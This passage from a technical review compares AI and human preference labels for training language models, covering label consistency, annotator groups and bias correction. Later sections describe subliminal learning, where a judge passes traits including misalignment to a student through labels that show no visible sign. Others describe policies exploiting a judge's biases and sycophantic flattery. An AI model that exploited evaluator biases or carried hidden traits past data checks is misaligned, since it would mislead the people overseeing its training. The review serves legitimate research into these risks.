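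About 20 people evaluated the trained models on 240 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. They chose the better response in each pair and marked whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory responses | Preferred to the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 62.9% | – |
| ChatGPT labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
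| ChatGPT labels, longer training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Labels with answer checking | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Training on ChatGPT's labels led the model to win more comparisons but give less satisfactory answers. In one example, both models correctly worked out the cost of a haircut with a tip, and the trained model won because it also showed the calculation. In another, the trained model added an incorrect explanation of a classical poem.

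The drop in satisfaction from 62.9 to 58.3 percent is a difference of 11 responses out of 240, which could be chance. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding is better evidence. It fell from 47.3 to 39.4 without answer checking, but stayed at 47.3 with it after the same amount of training. However, label accuracy in a category didn't predict the effect on that category. Scores on a math benchmark rose somewhat with ChatGPT's nearly random math labels but not with the corrected ones.

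Li and colleagues did not train a model on human labels, so their experiment can't show that human labels would have avoided the decline. They estimated that human labels would have cost about 150 yuan per prompt, compared with 0.32 yuan for ChatGPT's.

A win rate can also miss sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges choose flattering answers more often than people do, which is a reason to expect models trained on AI labels to differ in sycophancy from models trained on human labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined human preferences in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An experiment that compares sycophancy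 after training on human and AI labels therefore needs to separate prompts where the user is right from those where the user is wrong. Otherwise, a model that correctly agrees with users would look sycophantic.

### Consistent and noisy labelers in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted AI labelers that would let researchers develop training methods cheaply and then use those methods with human labels. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on 10,000 example answers, had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions, and collected labels from three sources:

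- 16 crowd workers, chosen for agreeing with the researchers on more than 70 percent of test questions
- a single GPT-4 labeler with one fixed prompt
- a simulated pool of 13 AI labelers with different models and prompts, with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random

The AI labelers looked like good substitutes for human labelers when judged only by agreement. A person matched the majority vote of three others 66 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the simulated pool before the random flips. The single GPT-4 labeler did at least as well.

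The sources differed much more in consistency. A single label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source 35 percent of the time for people, 10 percent for GPT-4 and 43 percent for the simulated pool with flipped labels.

This difference affected training. With human labels, policies improved as their reward-model scores rose, then got worse, the usual pattern of overoptimization. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but labels from the single GPT-4 labeler did not. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that it was safe to optimize much harder and that picking the best of 1,024 responses works much better than reinforcement learning. The human data showed the opposite ranking of the two methods.

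Random flips were probably the main reason the simulated pool behaved like people. The decline was strongest with both flips and 13 labelers, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns a label probability of g into 0.25 + 0.5g, so a response that won 90 percent of the time wins 70 percent. The same response is still preferred, but the reward model gets a weaker training signal and makes more mistakes that a policy can exploit.

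People compared responses to 805 instructions from policies trained by reinforcement learning against responses from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The aim was to see which AI source of labels was better for training a model for actual use.

| Source of training labels | Win rate, judged by people |
| --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 labeler | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
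| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

The pool that best imitated human inconsistency produced a policy no better than the starting model. GPT-4's labels did better but still left a gap of five points. The 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 10 points and again does not account for variation between runs.

The noisy pool is a better substitute when the outcome is a ranking of training methods. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results, but this includes existing models, such as GPT-4, that they only evaluated. Among the six methods they ran themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighboring pair out of order. This is encouraging but rests on few methods, since only four of the six learn from preference labels.

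### When an AI model also judges the outcome

In the overoptimization experiment, people evaluated the policies trained on human labels, and GPT-4 evaluated the policies trained on its own labels. This makes the lack of a decline among the GPT-4-label policies hard to interpret. GPT-4's consistent labels may have produced a more accurate reward model, or the policies may have learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences in ways that GPT-4 couldn't identify as faults. People evaluated only one GPT-4-label policy, which can't settle the question because detecting a decline requires a series of policies.

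An evaluator that shares the training judge's bias can overstate the quality of the policy trained on that judge's labels, even if the evaluator usually agrees with people. Suppose people like two policies equally, but the AI-label policy writes the longer response to 80 percent of prompts. An AI evaluator always agrees with people when they prefer the longer response, but picks the longer response 20 percent of the time when they prefer the shorter one. This evaluator agrees with people on 90 percent of pairs, but it gives the AI-label policy a win rate of 56 percent. With 1,000 prompts, the difference from 50 percent would be highly statistically significant.

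Differences of this size occur in practice. Dubois and colleagues had both people and their simulated pool, without the flips, compare several existing models with Davinci003. GPT-4 won 79 percent of the time according to the AI evaluators and 70 percent according to people. ChatGPT won 61 and 53 percent. The starting model of the training experiment won less often according to the AI evaluators, at 37 percent compared with 44 percent according to people. These differences of seven to nine points between evaluators are larger than the five-point gap between human and GPT-4 training labels.

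An experiment that ends with human evaluation still depends on AI judgment if an AI model helped decide what people would see. Lee and colleagues used win rates from a language model and a manual look at about a dozen examples to choose each final policy from four candidates that scored well on their own reward model. Their raters never saw the rejected candidates. People who evaluate policies can also share a bias with the people who labeled the training data. Dubois and colleagues found that both their crowd workers and their AI labelers favored longer responses.

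### Combining human and AI labels

A developer can combine human and AI labels, but doing so doesn't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for the summary pairs. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

Sending selected pairs to people may work better than sending random ones. If an AI judge differs from people on 10 percent of pairs, having people relabel exactly those pairs removes the difference, while having them relabel a random 10 percent removes only a tenth of it. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labels every pair, and people then correct selected pairs over several rounds. On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 percent after people had labeled 6 percent of the data. On summaries, it rose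 from 78.8 to 88.0 percent after people had labeled 7 percent. The HH-RLHF figure is far above the 76.0 percent that Lee and colleagues reached on that dataset's helpfulness pairs with human labels only, so RLTHF's test pairs were probably easier or cleaner. Reward-model accuracy also doesn't show how policies trained on these models would behave.

People can also guide the AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a collection of 40 million preference pairs this way. In the first stage, human annotators verify a small set of pairs, and language models label others after seeing similar pairs that humans had labeled. The researchers find pairs the current reward model gets wrong, look for similar ones to label next, and repeat the process eight times. In the second stage, two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs and one from the first stage,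 help decide which remaining pairs to keep, relabel or reverse.

In a one-round test, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models without them. The gap grew over the eight rounds. The full method, which used human guidance, raised the score to 83.0, while a version without that guidance ended at about 74.

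What counts as a human label matters a great deal here. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of working:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. Annotators without help did little better than the language models, while those who could look things up and run code did much better. These results therefore don't show that ordinary crowd labels are worth much more than AI labels.

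Most of the benchmarks' labels came from AI models or automatic checks, which raises the evaluator problem again. Liu and colleagues also had people check the second stage directly. These people agreed with 86 percent of the labels the two reward models kept and 92 percent of those the models reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71 and 60 percent.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

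Another option is to correct for the difference between the sources, so that the developer doesn't need to show that they are equal. Xia and colleagues do this for DPO in three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss on the large set of AI-labeled pairs.
2. On the smaller set with both kinds of label, compute the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human labels. The average difference estimates the bias.
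3. Subtract the estimated bias from the loss in the first step, and train the policy on the result.

If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, each pair in the second step also gets a weight. The weight is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labeled responses would produce that pair, divided by the probability that the model that wrote the human-labeled responses would produce it.

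The length example from earlier sections shows why this works. People choose the longer response 55 percent of the time and the judge does so 62 percent of the time. If a policy can change only its margin w in favor of longer responses, its expected loss is:

- with AI labels: −log σ(−w) − 0.62w
- estimated bias: (0.55 − 0.62)w = −0.07w
- after subtraction: −log σ(−w) − 0.55w

The last line equals the loss with human labels. With β = 0.1, the AI labels would lead to odds of about 134 to 1 in favor of a long response over an equally likely short one. The corrected loss brings these odds back to about 7 to 1.

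But the correction adds noise, because the developer must estimate the seven-point difference from a limited number of pairs. Suppose the human and AI labels disagree on 35 percent of the 500 pairs that have both. The standard error of the estimated difference is then about √(0.35/500), or 2.6 percentage points. If the developer used the 500 human labels alone, the standard error of people's rate of choosing the longer response would be only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. In this example, the AI labels help only if the AI judge disagrees with people on fewer than about a quarter of pairs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 L disagreed with individual human labels on about 22 to 31 percent of pairs.

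Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO mostly with simulated AI labels. They flipped 40 percent of a dataset's labels at random, then restored the original labels on 20 percent of the pairs. Naive mixing means ordinary DPO on all the resulting labels. In the last row of the table, the AI labels came from a weak language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and labels from a stronger one, Qwen3-30B, were used in place of human labels. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs.

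| Task | Starting model | Naive mixing | Debiased DPO | All original labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive movie reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI labeler | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates, measured against the starting model for movie reviews and against existing reference answers for the other tasks. On summaries, debiasing closed about 90 percent of the gap between naive mixing and training on all the original labels.

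Debiased DPO clearly beat naive mixing, but the experiments don't establish that the AI labels helped, because Xia and colleagues didn't train a policy on the restored 20 percent alone. The calculation above suggests that, with 40 percent disagreement, such a policy might have done as well or better.

Random flips are also a mild test of a method meant to correct systematic bias, since a response that everyone prefers still wins about 68 percent of the time after naive mixing. Some of the advantage of debiasing may therefore come from restoring signal strength, which a developer might partly achieve by training longer or lowering the KL penalty. A judge that consistently favors long or flattering responses would be a more relevant test.

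Xia and colleagues also debias identity preference optimization (IPO), a method from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. IPO directly maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats the reference policy's, minus a KL penalty. In the debiased version, the AI judge estimates this probability on new responses, and the human-labeled pairs are used to correct the estimate. The correction gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to write, so it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the labeled responses. Xia and colleagues prove that this method can estimate the probability more accurately than human labels alone if the judge's label probabilities approach people's as the data grow.

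The gains over naive mixing were smaller than for DPO. On summaries, the win rate rose from 66.2 to 71.7 percent, while training on all the original labels gave 85.3 percent. A variant that gave the human-labeled pairs more weight reached 77.6 percent, further evidence that much of the improvement came from those labels.

No people judged the trained policies in these experiments. A sentiment classifier scored the movie reviews, and GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and most of the dialogue for DPO. Qwen3-30B supplied the supposedly human labels and judged the results in the experiment with a weak AI labeler, as did Qwen3-1.7B in the main IPO experiments on summaries and dialogue. Where one model did both, the win rates measure how well each method recovered that model's preferences from corrupted labels, and a policy could score highly by exploiting a bias that people don't share.

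## Training experiments that compare groups of human annotators

Developers who rely on human labels must choose which people provide them, and labels from one group may not be interchangeable with labels from another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by splitting one set of ratings by annotator group and training a model on each part.

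### Ratings from the United States and Germany

The researchers recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, and each response had about three raters. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B, a model without safety filtering, so some were openly offensive. Raters judged on a five-point scale whether a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotypically biased. The researchers then turned the ratings into preference pairs for DPO.

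Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. The 18 percent is a reduction in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), so if 40 percent of women called a response toxic, about 35 percent of men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.27 times as high for conservative participants as for liberal ones, and 1.44 times as high for Black participants as for White ones.

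For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained one model on each set. They repeated this with seven uncensored open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table gives the average difference across the seven models, with approximate intervals derived from the published p-values.

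| Labels compared | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 | 0.002 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Every pair of groups would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, but none would pass with a margin of 0.05.

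Ali and colleagues also conclude that each effect was confined to the quality the model was trained on, because the differences on the other quality were not significant. Nonsignificant differences are weak evidence for that conclusion. They found that training on everyone's toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which suggests that the two qualities are linked.

Using GPT-4o mini as the evaluator is a bigger problem. Two experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed with 85 percent, so its error rate is larger than the differences it was used to measure. Its scores for emotional awareness may also match one group's judgments better than another's. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Those participants might have ranked the trained models differently.

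The groups also differ in ways other than the named trait. Half the participants lived in Germany, so differences between Black and White raters may partly reflect differences between countries. The groups may also have rated different responses. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of each quality. If the White participants' ratings were a random selection of the same size, only about a third of the responses in one set would also be in the other. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so the intervals don't account for how much the result would change with a different sample of women and men.

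### Rating scales and aggregation rules

The researchers also varied how they turned everyone's toxicity ratings into training data. They tried five ways of handling disagreement between raters:

| Rule | Change in toxicity after training |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
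| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The difference between women's and men's ratings did not exceed the differences due to these technical choices:

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
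| Every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

The first two differences are too close to rank, given their uncertainty, but the effect of the aggregation rule is larger. A developer who changed both the annotators and the rule could easily mistake the effect of the rule for a difference between annotators. The researchers tested scales and rules only on toxicity, so the comparison may not hold for emotional awareness.

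Ali and colleagues argue that keeping every rating worked well because disagreement between raters carries information. But averaging erases that disagreement and still worked almost as well, which suggests that the main benefit came from using all the ratings. Majority voting often ignores some of them. For example, when three people chose 1, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, there was no majority, so the researchers picked one of the tied ratings at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one rater's rating.

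The amount of data also differed. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of responses, so the unanimous set had only about 260 responses, compared with 5,475 ratings in the full set. But the amount of data can't explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both leave one rating per response.

### Labels built from surveys

Several experiments from 2026 build preference labels from survey answers instead of asking people to compare responses. This removes differences in skill and in how people read the labeling instructions, so the two sets of labels differ mainly in values. It also makes the labels much cleaner than real ones.

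Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used US opinion polls to simulate labelers. Each one preferred the response whose answer was most popular in their party. They trained two copies of a model on the same questions and candidate responses, one with labels from a pool that was 90 percent Democratic and the other with labels from a pool that was 90 percent Republican. They then tested both copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties.

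| Model | Questions with different answers |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These figures are averages over five training runs. In every run of every model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic labels chose the more Democratic answers on average. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs of a given model would be 1 in 32.

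Two copies of a model trained on the same labels would also differ on some questions, but the main experiment has no such pairs. A smaller experiment gives a rough estimate of this difference. As Törnberg and colleagues replaced increasing shares of each pool with labelers from the whole population, the share of questions that two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered differently fell from 31.9 to 3.8 percent. At the end both copies were learning from the same source, so the 3.8 percent probably reflects chance, though it comes from a single run.

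The gap depended heavily on the strength of training, as in the earlier example of overoptimization. With a weaker training setting, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to only 3.1 percent of questions, and the copies of Mistral-7B differed on only 3.8 percent.

Training on a group's opinions can also change behavior that the survey doesn't cover. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models on the most common answers of 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For groups defined by the same trait, the training data had the same questions and number of pairs. The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Training on Republican answers made all four models validate these people less, while training on Democratic answers made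 three of the four validate them more. Each model was trained only once per group.

Labels can be easy to tell apart and still produce similar models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn answers from a values survey into preference pairs. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each country's pairs. The copies kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' value profiles, which were measured in a separate study of managers.

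People still noticed an effect of the training. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose between a response from their country's model and one from the original Llama, based on which was more typical of their country's values. They picked the trained model with probability 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on human preference labels from India and Brazil. Evaluators favored the survey-based model over these models with probability 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, but the two datasets had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source.

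### Labels from real pools of people

The PRISM dataset is a natural choice for comparing groups because it contains real people's judgments along with their demographic details. However, participants wrote their own prompts, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Labels from two countries therefore differ in what people asked as well as in what they preferred.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general reward model on PRISM labels from each of seven countries. Average accuracy on new labels from the same country rose from 58.6 to 62.1 percent, although for South Africa it fell from 64.1 to 61.8. Some of the gain may come from training on PRISM data in general rather than on a particular country's preferences. Testing each reward model on the other countries' labels would help separate the two effects. The experiment measured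 only reward models, not policies.

Their preferred method gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the general reward model, partly because such labels are more likely to be errors. This is reasonable if most strong disagreement is noise, but if a country has strong and unusual preferences, the method suppresses what the developer wanted to learn.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, asked whether a more representative pool of annotators produces a different model. They used DPO to train Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either all PRISM labels or labels from a panel of 145 people chosen by lottery to match US demographics. A third version used everyone's labels, weighted by each person's chance of being on such a panel. Using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write, GPT-5.2 ranked the models'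 answers to 3,000 questions.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the panel beat the one trained on all labels 61.8 percent of the time (95 percent interval 60.2 to 63.4). The weighted version won only 52.0 percent of the time (50.6 to 53.4). This gap is surprising if representativeness explains the panel's lead, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average panel.

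The panel also supplied fewer pairs than the full dataset, 5,737 compared with 57,750. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each pair about 20 times and the full dataset's model saw each pair twice. When the researchers shortened the panel's training to about 12 passes, the ranking stayed the same, but 12 passes is still far more than two. The particular 145 people may also have been unusual, and only 56 of them were in PRISM's US sample. Training a model in the same way on labels from a panel of the same size, drawn without demographic quotas, would show how much of the lead came from representativeness.

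Group differences can also affect which finished model a developer chooses. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic trait, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups. The researchers did not train any models on these judgments, so the results apply only to labels and model selection.

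### Experts and crowd workers

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the experts in MultiPref, a dataset with two expert and two crowd labels on every pair, have a graduate degree in a relevant field. Their labels are less strongly linked to wordy answers than the crowd labels are, but we can't tell from this whether a model trained on expert labels would write shorter answers.

A developer could test whether annotator expertise changes the trained model by making four training sets, two labeled by experts and two by crowd workers, and training several replicate runs on each. The difference between models trained on the two expert sets would show how much models vary when the kind of labeler stays the same. If expert and crowd models differ no more than that, the developer has little reason to think that expertise changed the model, though showing equivalence would still require a margin that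 defines how small a difference is negligible.

About 26 percent of MultiPref's labels are ties, which researchers often discard. If experts declare more ties than crowd workers, discarding them leaves the two groups with different pairs. Keeping only the pairs that none of the four annotators called a tie avoids this, but it removes many pairs that are hard to judge. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response keeps every pair.

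### Values, skill and reading of the instructions

Two groups of annotators may label differently for at least three reasons: they want different things from a response, one group is better at spotting mistakes, or they understand the instructions differently. The models of group disagreement described earlier can measure a difference without identifying its cause. The cause matters because better tools can fix a lack of skill and clearer instructions can fix a misreading, but neither is likely to remove a difference in values.

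An experiment can separate these causes by having both groups label the same pairs and randomly assigning people within each group to different conditions. In this made-up example, the gap is the difference in how often the two groups choose the correct response on factual pairs, or the blunter response on pairs that differ only in tone.

| What labelers receive | Gap on factual pairs | Gap on tone pairs |
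| --- | --- | --- |
| Short instructions | 12 points | 15 points |
| Detailed instructions | 10 points | 6 points |
| Detailed instructions and the relevant facts | 1 point | 6 points |

Detailed instructions reduce the 15-point gap on tone by nine points, so much of that gap probably arose because the groups interpreted the task differently. Providing the facts removes nearly all of the remaining gap on factual pairs, which suggests a difference in skill or access to information. The six points left on tone are the most likely to reflect a difference in values.

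Detailed instructions can also hide a difference in values by specifying what to prefer. Two groups told to choose the gentler response may comply equally and still disagree about whether gentleness is good. The developer can check by asking annotators two questions about each pair, first which response the instructions favor and then which one they prefer themselves. Different answers to the first question suggest that the groups read the instructions differently. If the groups agree on the first question but not the second, they probably differ in values.

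In Ali and colleagues' study, all annotators saw a definition of toxicity that included "rudeness" and "disrespect". We can't tell from the ratings alone whether women and men read those words differently, or agreed on what was rude but differed in how much they minded it.

The experiment also needs a comparison between groups that differ only by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting respondents at random into pseudo-groups. Suppose models trained on women's and men's labels differ by 0.035 in toxicity. If models trained on random halves of the same people often differ by 0.03, gender explains little of the difference. If they rarely differ by more than 0.01, gender is a much better explanation, provided the women and men are similar in age, politics and country.

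To learn which cause affects the trained model, the developer has to train a separate model on each group's labels from each condition. If the groups' models differ under short instructions but are within the margin of each other under detailed ones, using the detailed instructions may be enough to make the pools interchangeable for that outcome.

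## Traits that pass from an AI judge to a model through its labels

Groups of people with different values usually choose different responses on the topics that divide them, so a tester can see the difference by comparing their labels on pairs about those topics. An AI judge can also pass a trait to a trained model through labels on pairs unrelated to that trait.

This is a form of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment, a tendency toward harmful behavior, spread the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in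 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Madl (2026) explains in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step on anything the first model writes either moves the second model's weights toward the first's or has no effect in that direction. But a preference label contains at most one bit of information about the model that produced it, far less than text does.

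### A judge that ranks number sequences

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone are enough. A neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a judge whose instructions said that it loved cats, lions or pandas determined which sequences counted as better. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. For each animal, the researchers used DPO to train the student under three conditions:

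- normal, with the judge's labels
- swapped, with every label reversed
- control, with labels from a judge that had no animal preference

The normal and swapped models learn from the same sequences, so any difference between them must come from the labels or chance. The researchers asked each model for its favorite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the answers. The shifts below are on the paper's own preference scale.

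| Animal | Normal minus control | Swapped minus control | Normal minus swapped | Questions on which the normal model favored the animal more than the swapped model did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The results for cats and lions are as expected if the labels carried the preference, but the panda result is close to chance. The researchers suspect that transfer works better when the judge's model already favors the animal. They trained only one model per condition, so the data don't show how much two runs with the same labels would differ. They write in the abstract that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of labeling and training. It did when they fine-tuned the student directly on the preferred sequences, but with DPO it shrank for all three animals.

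A more serious limitation is that the researchers ranked the sequences by how much the animal preference changed the judge's log-probabilities, without asking the judge for a verdict. Developers don't normally collect labels this way. When the researchers did ask the judge to choose between two sequences, the results were inconsistent. With a judge that differed only in its instructions, the normal model favored the animal more than the swapped model did on 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas.

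Magistrali and colleagues interpret those figures as a failure to transmit the preference. But 0 percent means the model trained on reversed labels favored cats more on every question. That could be a real effect in the wrong direction or ordinary variation between runs, and only replicate runs could distinguish the two. When the judge had been fine-tuned to have the preference, the figures ranged from 0 to 84 percent.

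### Paired runs under two judges

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran many more replicates and used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The student wrote only lists of made-up words or lists of numbers, eight for each prompt. The judge scored them, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely. Each score was the log-probability that the judge gave to the list, so this experiment didn't use written verdicts either.

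The researchers trained students in pairs that started from the same weights and saw the same prompts. In one pair, for example, a judge that preferred sloths scored one student and a judge that preferred lemurs scored the other. The preference margin B is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. Transfer, written S, is half the difference between the two students' changes in B:

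S = ½ × [(change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge)]

In one setting, B fell by 0.59 on average under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Both groups of students drifted toward lemurs for reasons unrelated to either judge's preference, but the sloth judge's students drifted less, so S is +0.09. Without the lemur judge's students for comparison, the sloth judge would appear to have reduced its students' preference for sloths. Across all settings, the shared drift varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the transfer did.

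Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two students (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B), two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two cells because too few of the student's lists followed the required format. At a 5 percent false discovery rate, 17 cells showed transfer, always in the direction of the judge's preference. With the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, 10 cells showed transfer at a 10 percent rate. Each cell had 8 to 28 pairs of runs, and Kim and Choi caution that the cells without detected transfer don't show that transfer was absent.

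The effects were small. An S of 0.035 means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave both names the same probability, the other would favor one by about 52 to 48. The largest S among the 17 cells, 0.082, corresponds to a factor of only 1.18. The students' choices shifted in two of the 12 cells where the researchers sampled actual answers, but neither shift is significant after correction for multiple tests.

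To test whether the difference between the judges caused the transfer, Kim and Choi retrained the students in two cells, giving both students in each pair the average of the two judges' scores. The students' behavior changed about as much as before, but the transfer disappeared. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other.

### Why agreement and content checks miss the difference

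The part of the scores that differed between the two judges accounted for only a few percent of the scores' variance. If that share were 4 percent, the judges' scores would have a correlation of 0.92, and the judges would prefer the same list in roughly 87 percent of pairs. People agree with one another far less often in most preference datasets, so either judge would look like an excellent replacement for the other.

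Reading the training data wouldn't expose the trait, because the student wrote every list and the rules excluded the animals' names. In the lists of made-up words, judges favored letters from their own animal's name. In the lists of numbers, each judge favored either larger or smaller numbers. A classifier such as J-Detector, which relies on features like length and hedging words, has no feature designed for either pattern. A two-sample test with repeated labels could show that the judges differ, but not what a student would learn from the difference.

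These patterns also raise doubts about whether the student always picks up a preference. Judges told that they hated an animal mostly kept the same leaning toward larger or smaller numbers. Kim and Choi also retrained six cells with different instructions. Transfer occurred in five when the judge was told it loved the animal, in three when it was told it hated the animal, and in two when the instructions only mentioned the animal. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from merely naming the animal in the judge's instructions.

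### Judges from other models

In the main experiment, the judge was always a version of the student's own model. When Kim and Choi had Qwen judge the Llama student and Llama judge the Qwen student, none of the 46 cells met their criterion for transfer. Neither did any of 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, half of which came from the student's own family. The new judges' scores did reflect the animal preference, but these judges favored different lists than the student's own model did. Their preference-related score differences never correlated above 0.12 with those of the student's own model.

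The comparisons with the other family used eight pairs of runs per cell, so they could have missed small effects. Every cell with established transfer had at least 16 pairs. Kim and Choi's direct comparison of the two kinds of judge is better evidence. Over all 46 cells, transfer was clearly larger when the judge was the student's own model than when it was from the other family.

When evaluating models, judges also favor those trained on text from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures this bias with a score that averaged 23.6 percent when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9 percent when a model from the same series had, and 2.8 percent when the models came from different series. A judge from an unrelated family is therefore a sensible choice for both labeling and evaluation, although it may still have its own biases.

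### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would want to keep out of a chatbot. One judge's instructions said that it valued being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge's instructions said that it valued being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only lists of made-up words or numbers, and the rules excluded both adjectives in each pair. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of runs.

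After 80 training steps, six cells showed transfer, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The strongest result came from the Qwen student writing made-up words under harsh and gentle judges, where the average transfer was 0.95 standard deviations. This figure compares the average with the variation between pairs of runs, so it shows that the effect was consistent, not that it was large. The students' probabilities of choosing particular descriptions of themselves moved toward the judge's trait in three cells, by at most one percentage point.

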